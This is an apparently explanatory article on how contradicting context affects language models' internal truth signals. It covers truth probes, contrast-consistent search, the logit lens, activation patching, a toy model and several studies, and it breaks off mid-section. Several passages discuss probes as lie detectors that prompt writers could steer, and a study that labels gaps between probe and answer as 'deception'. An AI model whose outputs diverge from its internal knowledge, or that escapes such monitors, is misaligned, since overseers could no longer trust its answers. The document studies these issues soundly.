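# When context contradicts what a language model knows: what happens to its internal representation of truth

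## Stored facts, contradicting context and the ways to read truth inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training leaves many facts in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Asked only "What is the capital of Australia?", a capable model answers Canberra. This is a *stored fact*, one the model gives correctly without context because training put it in the weights. Much of the literature calls this "parametric knowledge". Now suppose a document above the question repeatedly states that the capital is Sydney. Such a statement is a *contextual claim*, and if the model then answers Sydney, that is an *override*.

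"Override" describes only the model's output. The internal signal that marked Canberra as correct may now mark Sydney as correct, or it may still mark Canberra while the last steps of the computation produce "Sydney". The output is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to detect false output by reading internal signals. If those signals follow the prompt, whoever writes the prompt also controls the detector's result.

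### What there is to read

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. Each layer reads the vector at each position and adds another vector to it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

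Most layers have two parts: feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Only attention heads can carry the word "Sydney" from the document to the position where the answer forms. They also carry the stored fact. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing the residual stream, describes a "handoff" in which attention at particular layers moves what the model has retrieved about a subject to the last token. Canberra and Sydney can therefore both end up in the same vector, and the later layers then determine which one becomes the answer.

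In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A false claim therefore cannot change the vectors at tokens before it, so an experiment on contradicting context has to measure the vectors after the claim.

### Truth probes

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that takes one residual-stream vector and returns a score for how true the statement is. To build one, the experimenter starts with statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with the right country in some rows and a wrong one in others, and did the same for Spanish vocabulary and comparisons between numbers. The experimenter runs each statement through the model, saves the vector at one chosen layer and token, and labels it true or false. Standard statistical methods then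 find a *truth direction* in the space of vectors, along which the true statements score high and the false ones low. A new statement's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

Two common ways to find the direction are logistic regression and the difference of class means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels. The difference of class means is computed directly, by subtracting the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the direction of some other feature is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to avoid the interference. The tilted direction can separate true statements from false ones very well without being the one the model uses.

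Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the vectors of false statements and measuring how far the model's TRUE-or-FALSE answer shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one. With probes trained on the city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they scored 0.55 and 0.58. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found something the model acts on.

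Research in 2023 found that true and false statements separate linearly in the larger LLaMA-2 models, and that the separation often carries over between topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The separation did not just reflect how likely the text was. In negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in…"), the most likely ending is the false one, and a probe trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on data of that kind. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later built a one-layer model in which such a separation arises from training, described in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). Transfer has proved less consistent than it first appeared. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists evaluations that found weak transfer to new datasets and sensitivity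 to paraphrases and typos. Researchers still dispute whether a probe measures truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as what most people believe.

Marks and Tegmark use "true" to mean factually true, so "Paris is in Egypt" counts as false even when the prompt has asked for a wrong answer. Likewise, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" keeps the label "true" when it follows a document that says the capital is Sydney. The experiment tests whether the probe's scores still agree with that label.

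The usual measure of agreement is *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example (here, a true statement) above a random negative one. Two true and two false statements make four pairs, and if the probe scores the true statement higher in three of them, AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5. Lower values mean the ranking tends to be reversed. At 0.1, the probe scores the false statement higher in nine pairs out of ten, which is a strong signal with the wrong sign. Because AUROC depends only on order, a context that lowers every score by the same amount does not change it, even if every statement now falls below the cut-off for "true".

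### Finding the direction without labels

Labels come from people, who may not know the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

Take the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Do this for many questions and save the vectors. Then subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors, so that the probe cannot succeed just by spotting the last word. Finally, train a linear probe p to make the sum of two losses small:

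- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could minimize this loss by uselessly assigning 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 and 0.25. The confidence loss would also fail alone, because a probe could minimize it by assigning 0 to everything. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 for the first pair of scores.

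Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on much of the test material. The two losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate. This limits what CCS can show about the effects of context. If a false document reversed the model's truth signal, a CCS probe trained afresh with that document in the context could not reveal the reversal, but a probe fitted beforehand and then frozen could.

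Burns and colleagues also ran an early version of the Canberra experiment, putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of their models barely reacted, but accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% for UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The accuracy of CCS on the encoder's vectors changed little (82.1% before, 83.8% after), while on the decoder's vectors it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the output's accuracy did. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions in the same place had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drops rather than the falsehoods. This somewhat weakens the evidence that the encoder kept representing the truth while the decoder's representation shifted to match the prompt.

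### The logit lens and activation patching

Unlike a truth probe, the *logit lens* needs no training data. It takes the vector at a middle layer, applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, and lists the tokens that would score highest if the computation stopped there. Run layer by layer at the position just before the answer, it might show nothing sensible at layer 10, "Canberra" at layer 20 and "Sydney" at layer 30 (an invented sequence), which would suggest that one answer had displaced another.

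This evidence is only suggestive. The word "Sydney" is in the prompt, so a high score for it may reflect copying rather than any assessment of geography. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, points out that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The middle layers may also hold information in a different format from the one the output matrix is trained to decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and adds a small learned translation for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens bases its translation on the average effect of a layer's vector on the top of the network. Not finding "Canberra" at layer 15 with the plain logit lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

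Probes and lenses do not show that the model uses the information they find. To test that, researchers intervene on the model's activations, most often by *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run into another to see whether it causes a difference in output. The method in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) applies to the capital of Australia example as follows.

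1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, say "The guidebook gives Canberra as the capital. The capital of Australia is" and the same text with "Sydney".
2. Run the Canberra prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the Sydney prompt, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" with those of an untouched run.
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

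If replacing one activation brings Canberra back, that activation was *sufficient* to restore the answer. The reverse experiment copies an activation from the Sydney run into the Canberra run to test whether the original activation was *necessary* to keep the answer. When two components are each sufficient, disrupting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who ran only the reverse test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components that take over when another component fails. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

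Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both guidebook sentences name a capital, so patching misses any part of the model that responds to a capital having just been named, regardless of which city it is. The result also may not hold for other kinds of prompts, such as a long conversation.

### Move, stay and split

A *readout* is any measurement taken from a model's internal activations, such as a probe score or a token decoded by the logit lens. When a claim in the context contradicts a stored fact, a readout can *move* to follow the claim, *stay* with the stored fact, or *split*, following the claim at some layers and the stored fact at others. The table gives invented scores from a truth probe on the statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in an imaginary 32-layer model.

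| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Canberra |
| Sydney document, move | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| Sydney document, stay | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 | Sydney |
| Sydney document, split | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.07 | Sydney |

The output is Sydney in all three rows with the document. Here the stored fact appears in the middle layers and the claim at the end, but a split need not run in that order. An experimenter who read only layer 16 in this example would report "stay", and one who read only layer 32 would report "move". Choosing the most accurate layer does not solve this problem. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested, so a study that chooses this way will tend to sample the middle and miss whatever happens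 later.

Real results are also less clear-cut than the table. A score that drops from 0.95 to 0.60 has weakened but not flipped from true to false. Scoring the rival statement, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", helps to interpret such a drop. If both scores fall together, the context has disturbed the readout without shifting it towards the rival statement.

### Where in the text the reading is taken

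Each vector inside the model belongs to a layer and a token position, and Marks and Tegmark used patching to find out which positions matter. Their prompt ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they replaced its vectors, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing vectors in three regions shifted the answer towards TRUE. The first region was the city's name, where the vector probably encodes which city it is. The second was the last word of the statement and its full stop. The third was the end of the prompt, just before the answer, where the output matrix already decodes the vector into words like "true". They interpreted the vectors in the second region as holding the statement's truth value. They trained their probes on the full stop because vectors at the last word sometimes grouped by the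 word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false.

A probe can read the Canberra example at three positions. At the full stop of "The capital of Australia is Canberra." it scores a finished statement. After "The capital of Australia is", there is no statement to score yet. The vector there mostly concerns which word comes next, so a readout should be close to the output almost by construction. The third position is the answer token, where the city has already been given. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, cites work showing that truth signals concentrate in answer tokens. But if the answer token is "Sydney", the probe scores Sydney as the answer, so a low score means the stored fact stayed. Two studies can report opposite results on the same model because one read the full stop and the other read the position just before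 the answer.

### Probes and answers disagree without any misleading context

Papers in this field often refer to a model's beliefs. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) call their instruments "belief probes" and interpret the output as a degree of belief. The word is convenient, and it is harmless as long as it means only the number that a stated instrument gives at a stated layer and position, with no claim about a mind. It should not suggest a single quantity either. *Not One Belief* cites a finding that the direction a probe uses to predict whether an answer is right is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the confidence a model expresses in words.

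Probes and direct questions can also give different results when nothing is misleading the model. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Probes were more accurate in every comparison, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on one set of yes-or-no questions and by more than twenty on a set of factual assertions (71.0% against 50.4%). Some earlier writers had called such gaps deception. Liu and colleagues used the term only when the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong, without implying intent, and they found a significant number of these cases in only one of their three datasets. In most disagreements, either the probe or the answer was uncertain. The model's answers did better than the probe on some questions, and a weighted mixture of the two did better than either alone in four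 of six comparisons.

Later measurements gave mixed results. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often a correct answer ranked above a wrong one, first by the models' output probabilities and then by a probe. The probe's relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in a thousand attempts.

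Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, suspect that much of this hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output logits. They gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid, and it answered YES to every one. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's YES and NO logits also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. All the gaps fell on the YES side of the threshold, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding internal vectors to a detector that already had all the externally visible information raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on an open-ended task and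 0.039 on multiple choice. On the open-ended task, though, the external information was so good that there was little left to add.

So if a probe favours Canberra while the model answers Sydney, that alone does not show that the document caused the gap. The same model may have an equally large gap without the document. Canberra may also have the second-highest output logit, in which case the logits would reveal it without a probe.

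## A one-layer model in which a false sentence weakens a stored fact

The simplest case is a model small enough to solve on paper, which Ravfogel and colleagues built to explain why training produces a truth direction. Its equations also show that the model marks a false sentence as false and then becomes less confident about the next stored fact, even when that fact is about something else.

According to the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, true statements in training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore assign a higher probability to the second. The hypothesis doesn't require clues from style, unlike an earlier proposal that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful kinds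 of writers, which they recognise by their style.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether the event happened and how certain that is. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled with certainty, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were spread at random across articles, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. Finding one false mention therefore raises the chance that another mention in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%.

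This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. The label records whether the article presents the event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place is labeled certainly false. In these figures, denied events cluster in the same articles, but false claims may or may not do the same.

### What a model gains by tracking truth

The toy data reduce the hypothesis to four-token sequences x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "Australia Canberra Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each sequence, the generator sets a variable T to "true" with probability ρ. If T is true, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from the full list of attributes, which might give "Australia Ottawa Japan Lima". The model isn't given T, but it can infer T by comparing y with the attribute it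 has stored for x.

In training, a model that gave probability p to the token that actually came next incurs a loss of −log₂ p bits. Imagine two models that have both memorized every correct attribute and now have to predict y′. One ignores T and the other tracks it. If the list of attributes is long, with A entries, they compare as follows:

- In a true sequence, the model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ, and the model that tracks T gives it 1. Tracking saves log₂(1/ρ) bits.
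- In a false sequence, the model that ignores T gives each wrong attribute a probability of (1−ρ)/A, and the model that tracks T gives it 1/A. Tracking saves log₂(1/(1−ρ)) bits.

True sequences make up a share ρ of the data and false ones 1−ρ, so the average saving is

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1−ρ) log₂(1/(1−ρ)),

which is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in a single toss of the coin.

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Saving on a true sequence | Saving on a false sequence | Average saving |
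|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

When nearly all the text is true, tracking truth brings only a small gain on average, and about four fifths of that gain comes from the rare false sequences.

### How a true pair cancels

Ravfogel and colleagues analyse a model with one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward block. The head gives equal weight to every token so far. It multiplies each token's vector by a *value matrix*, W, averages the results and adds the average to the vector at the current position. Each vector has an input side, which records the token the model has read, and an output side, which supplies the logits. Every subject and attribute has its own slot on each side.

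They trained this model with 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, and W settled into a regular structure:

- W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)
- W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here e stands for an input slot, u for an output slot, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject that has attribute y. All four coefficients are positive, so a subject adds its stored attribute on the output side and subtracts itself on the input side. An attribute adds its subject on the input side and subtracts itself on the output side.

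The table sets all four coefficients to 1 and adds up the contributions of a subject and an attribute.

| | Australia (input) | Canada (input) | Canberra (output) | Ottawa (output) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Australia" | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| From "Canberra" | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| From "Ottawa" | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum for "Australia Canberra" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
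| Sum for "Australia Ottawa" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |

The true pair cancels completely, while the false pair leaves four nonzero entries. With other coefficients the true pair may not fully cancel, but its squared length is always smaller than the false pair's, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. The squared length therefore depends on whether the sentence matches the fact the model has stored.

### How normalization produces a truth direction

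Before normalization, a linear probe cannot use the difference in length to separate true pairs from false ones. For example, swapping the capitals in the true pairs "Australia Canberra" and "Canada Ottawa" gives two false pairs whose vectors have the same sum as those of the true pairs. Any linear score therefore has the same average for both groups, so no cut-off can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

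Normalization divides each vector by its own length. Every vector at a given position contains a marker for that position, which has the same value each time. Dividing by a larger length shrinks the marker more, so the vector's original length can be worked out from the marker's size after normalization. When the coefficients are 1 and the contributions from position cancel out, the squared length at the attribute's position is 2 after a true pair and 3 after a false one. (It rises by only 1 because the head averages over two tokens, which halves each of the four leftover entries.) The marker therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.71 after a true pair and to 0.58 after a false one. A probe that reads only the marker, with a cut-off of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly, so the truth direction in this model is the direction of the marker, which is constant before normalization.

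The same division affects the next prediction. At "Japan", the head's average adds 1/3 to Tokyo's output slot. After "Australia Canberra", normalization turns this into a score of 0.27, and every other attribute scores 0. After "Australia Ottawa", the leftover entries make the vector longer, so normalization lowers Tokyo's score to 0.24. One of those entries also gives Canberra a score of 0.24. These figures leave out the contributions from position. The model multiplies the scores by about 9 before converting them to probabilities, so Tokyo is about 11 times as likely as any other attribute after the true pair, but only as likely as Canberra after the false one.

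Ravfogel and colleagues prove both effects for any value matrix with this structure. Their theorem on predictions shows that the second subject's correct attribute scores higher than every alternative after a true pair, but that this margin is zero after a false pair. Their theorem on the truth direction shows that no linear rule can separate true from false pairs at the attribute's position without normalization, but that one can with normalization whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero.

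The proof about predictions assumes two different subjects, so it does not cover a direct contradiction such as "Australia Ottawa Australia". For this sequence, with the coefficients at 1, the equations give Canberra a score of 0.5, because both mentions of Australia add to it, and Ottawa a score below zero. The model would answer Canberra, by a wider margin than it answers Tokyo after a true pair. So the false sentence does not override the stored fact it contradicts, though it does weaken stored facts about other subjects.

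### Memory first, truth later

In a larger version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, including the embeddings and the attention pattern, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. They fitted truth probes throughout training. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1, whether the preceding pair was true or false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower the correct attribute's probability after a false pair.

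This order makes sense, because the model must memorise facts before it can compare a sentence with them, and at ρ = 0.99 the comparison saves only 0.08 bits. A higher share of true sequences delayed the truth direction further. It still emerged at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contain no false sequences. The smaller model with fixed attention, however, developed the direction even at ρ = 1, so it could tell false sequences from true ones without training on any false ones. When attention was trainable and all the data were true, the head learned to ignore the earlier pair, so the model could not compare that pair with its memory.

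As the theorem predicts, probes on the larger model did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it. In a model of width 256 with 512 facts, Ravfogel and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject, where the model is about to predict, but only 0.57 at the first attribute, where the false statement ends. So the probe at "Japan" is scoring the earlier pair. In four of five runs, three-layer models instead computed the signal at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject.

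### False sentences before a question in pretrained models

To move closer to real language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, with feed-forward blocks and up to nine layers, on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements with true and false endings. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again memorized first and separated true from false later, and they assigned the stored fact a lower probability after a false sentence. Because the researchers built this pairing into the data, the result shows that ordinary transformers can learn from it, but not that they learn the same thing from natural text.

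A test on Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text, avoids this problem. The model completed CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks, after reading either true or false sentences of the same kind. Across 128 sets of sentences, replacing two true sentences with two false ones divided the probability of the correct answer by 4.55, so a probability of 80% would fall to about 18%. Some of this difference may come from the true sentences raising the probability rather than the false ones lowering it.

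A linear classifier separated true from false CounterFact sentences with over 95% accuracy at every middle and late layer of this model. Ravfogel and colleagues then added three times the difference between the class means at every position in layer 11. This push towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction influences the answer. But the push could raise that probability whatever had caused it to drop, so the experiment does not establish that the false sentences lowered it by acting along this direction. The researchers also did not compare the classifier's scores for the same statement with and without false sentences before it, so we cannot tell whether the false sentences changed those scores.

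They also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved during training. Each input consisted of four CounterFact statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones (measured as a difference in entropy), and how well a probe distinguished the two kinds of context.

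| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The extra uncertainty kept growing after memorization levelled off, which resembles the toy model's second phase. But the phases overlap heavily, perhaps because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. In Pythia, the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates it. False context therefore affects confidence in real models too, but the mechanism may differ from the toy model's.

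*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives some support to the broader idea that the truth signal comes from a comparison with memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs about common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.79 on CounterFact, where it completed only 32% of a sample of prompts correctly. Across fourteen models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward blocks at the layer where the direction was easiest to read. Both findings fit the toy model, although the two sets of facts differ in other ways besides how well Qwen knows them.

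A single fixed truth direction is harder to find in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer, emerge earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and change with the instructions in the prompt. None of this variation can arise in the toy model, which has one layer, one kind of fact and no instructions.

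### Random errors and one particular false claim

"Truth" in the toy model means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute is by far the most common, because the errors are spread over the whole list of attributes. If a false attribute followed a subject more often than the true one in training, it would become the stored fact, and the model would mark the true statement as false.

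In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied how much a model's preference for correct solutions depends on the errors in its training data being random. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each paired with a correct and a wrong solution. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, which amounts to no preference because the wrong solutions were slightly more probable simply for being shorter. When such wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, models preferred the wrong one in 72% of pairs,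 and at four to one they did so in 90%. In one test with a differently constructed rule, however, the correct solutions kept a small lead. Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, so his results do not show what a truth probe would have detected.

Random errors also limit what the toy model can explain about context. After a false pair, every attribute is equally likely to come next, so the best a model can do is become less certain. If the generator gave each subject one fixed false attribute, the best prediction after a false pair would be the next subject's false attribute, so predicting well would require switching from one set of answers to another. False demonstrations that all follow the same wrong rule are closer to the fixed-attribute case.

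A document that repeatedly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is another different case, because it supplies the false answer. The toy model cannot copy that answer, because its value matrix lowers the score of any attribute it has just read. The equations therefore explain why a model might lose confidence in Canberra or Tokyo, but not why it would answer Sydney. Context also cannot reverse the toy model's truth readout, because the facts it compares against are in W, which stays fixed after training. However, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes conversations that reverse a factuality readout in larger models.

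## A single sentence or passage that contradicts memory

In the toy model, a false sentence could lower confidence but could not change what the model treated as true. This may not hold in a pretrained model. The simplest test is to compare a statement's probe score with and without a sentence or two placed before it. Schouten and colleagues did this with Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo 7B, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

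### Premises that the prompt calls incorrect

Each prompt gave one or more *premises* and then a *hypothesis* that they supported or contradicted. Some prompts came from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with the facts needed to answer them. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York lies in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis is one of the two answers. After each premise, the prompt adds that it "is correct" or "is incorrect". Each "is incorrect" contradicts a fact that the model has probably stored.

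The other prompts came from SNLI, which pairs descriptions of pictures with further statements about them. For example, the description "Four children are playing in some water" supports the statement that the children are wet. The model never sees the picture, so it has no stored fact for the prompt to contradict.

The hypothesis also ended in "correct" or "incorrect", and the probes read the vector at that last word. As in CCS, the final score combined both versions. Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses with nothing before them and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They define the *premise effect* as the change that an affirmed premise makes to the hypothesis's score:

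PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here p(h) is the score of the hypothesis alone, and p(h; q⁺) is its score after a premise that the prompt calls correct. A premise that the prompt calls incorrect, q⁻, could affect the score in two opposite ways. The model might take the prompt at its word and treat the premise as false, or it might go by its own view of the premise and disregard the label. Each possibility has an error score, which is zero when the probe's output fits it perfectly:

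- taking assertions as true: E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}
- relying on its own view: E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after a supporting premise, a premise effect of 0.3. If calling the premise incorrect brings the score back to 0.5, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1, but if the score stays at 0.8, E3 is 1 and E4 is 0. The two errors add up to at least 1, so no probe can keep both low.

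The table gives average results for logistic regression probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each at its most accurate layer. The error scores are averages over individual items, so they can't be calculated directly from the other columns.

| Dataset and probe training | Layer | Supported hypothesis: premise affirmed → denied | Contradicted hypothesis: premise affirmed → denied | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
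| EntailmentBank, without premises | 16 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 18 | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, without premises | 15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI, with premises | 21 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

On the science questions, E3 is low and E4 is high, so the readout mostly followed the prompt. Denying true premises narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, but right answers still scored higher on average. These scores are also for the conclusion, not the denied fact. Someone who doubts that New York is in the northern hemisphere, for example, may still remember that its shortest days come in December.

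The picture descriptions gave nearly the opposite result. With the probe trained on premises, calling the description incorrect had little effect, which produced a low E4. The model had never seen the pictures, so the low E4 can't mean that it relied on prior knowledge of the premise, which is how a low E4 is supposed to be interpreted. More likely, the description's content raised the score of any hypothesis that matched it, and the word "incorrect" did little to reverse this. A low E4 is therefore weak evidence that a model is relying on prior knowledge.

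Schouten and colleagues found no layer of this model at which a probe on the science questions both beat chance and ignored the premises. If the model kept a judgement of the hypothesis that didn't depend on context, these probes did not detect it. The balance between the two errors did vary by layer in OLMo. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version responded much more than the original version to whether the prompt called a premise correct. From this one pair of models, Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

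Irrelevant premises also changed the scores. The researchers replaced the real premises with unrelated statements, or with strings of random letters that the prompt called correct. For the first probe in the table, random letters changed the score 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated statements 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The corresponding probe for the larger Llama, trained without premises, had higher ratios of 1.80 and 1.45. The ratios ignore direction, so they include shifts that would cancel out when averaged over many items. Even so, a change in one statement's score is poor evidence that the model has taken in what the context says.

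The last experiment tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama, the researchers pushed the vectors at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" by the distance between the average true and false vectors. Supported hypotheses then scored lower, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted hypotheses scored higher. The direction from logistic regression had less effect than the difference of means, as Marks and Tegmark also found when they changed the model's answers. So the truth direction carries some of the influence of one sentence on the next, as it does in the toy model. Unlike in the toy model, this influence depends on what the sentences mean, since the same push raised the scores of some hypotheses and lowered others.

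### How far a passage turns the truth vector

A fixed probe cannot show whether the truth direction changes when the model reads a passage. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma tested this in four instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They wrote four prompts for each statement, instructing the model to support or refute it, with or without a passage. A completion counts as true if it supports a true statement or refutes a false one, and as false otherwise.

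They saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to write. The *truth vector* of a statement at a given layer is the vector for the true completion minus the vector for the false one. This gives one truth vector with the passage, v_c, and one without it, v_nc, which they compared in two ways:

- angle: θ = arccos[(v_c · v_nc) / (|v_c| |v_nc|)]
- relative magnitude: |v_c|² / |v_nc|²

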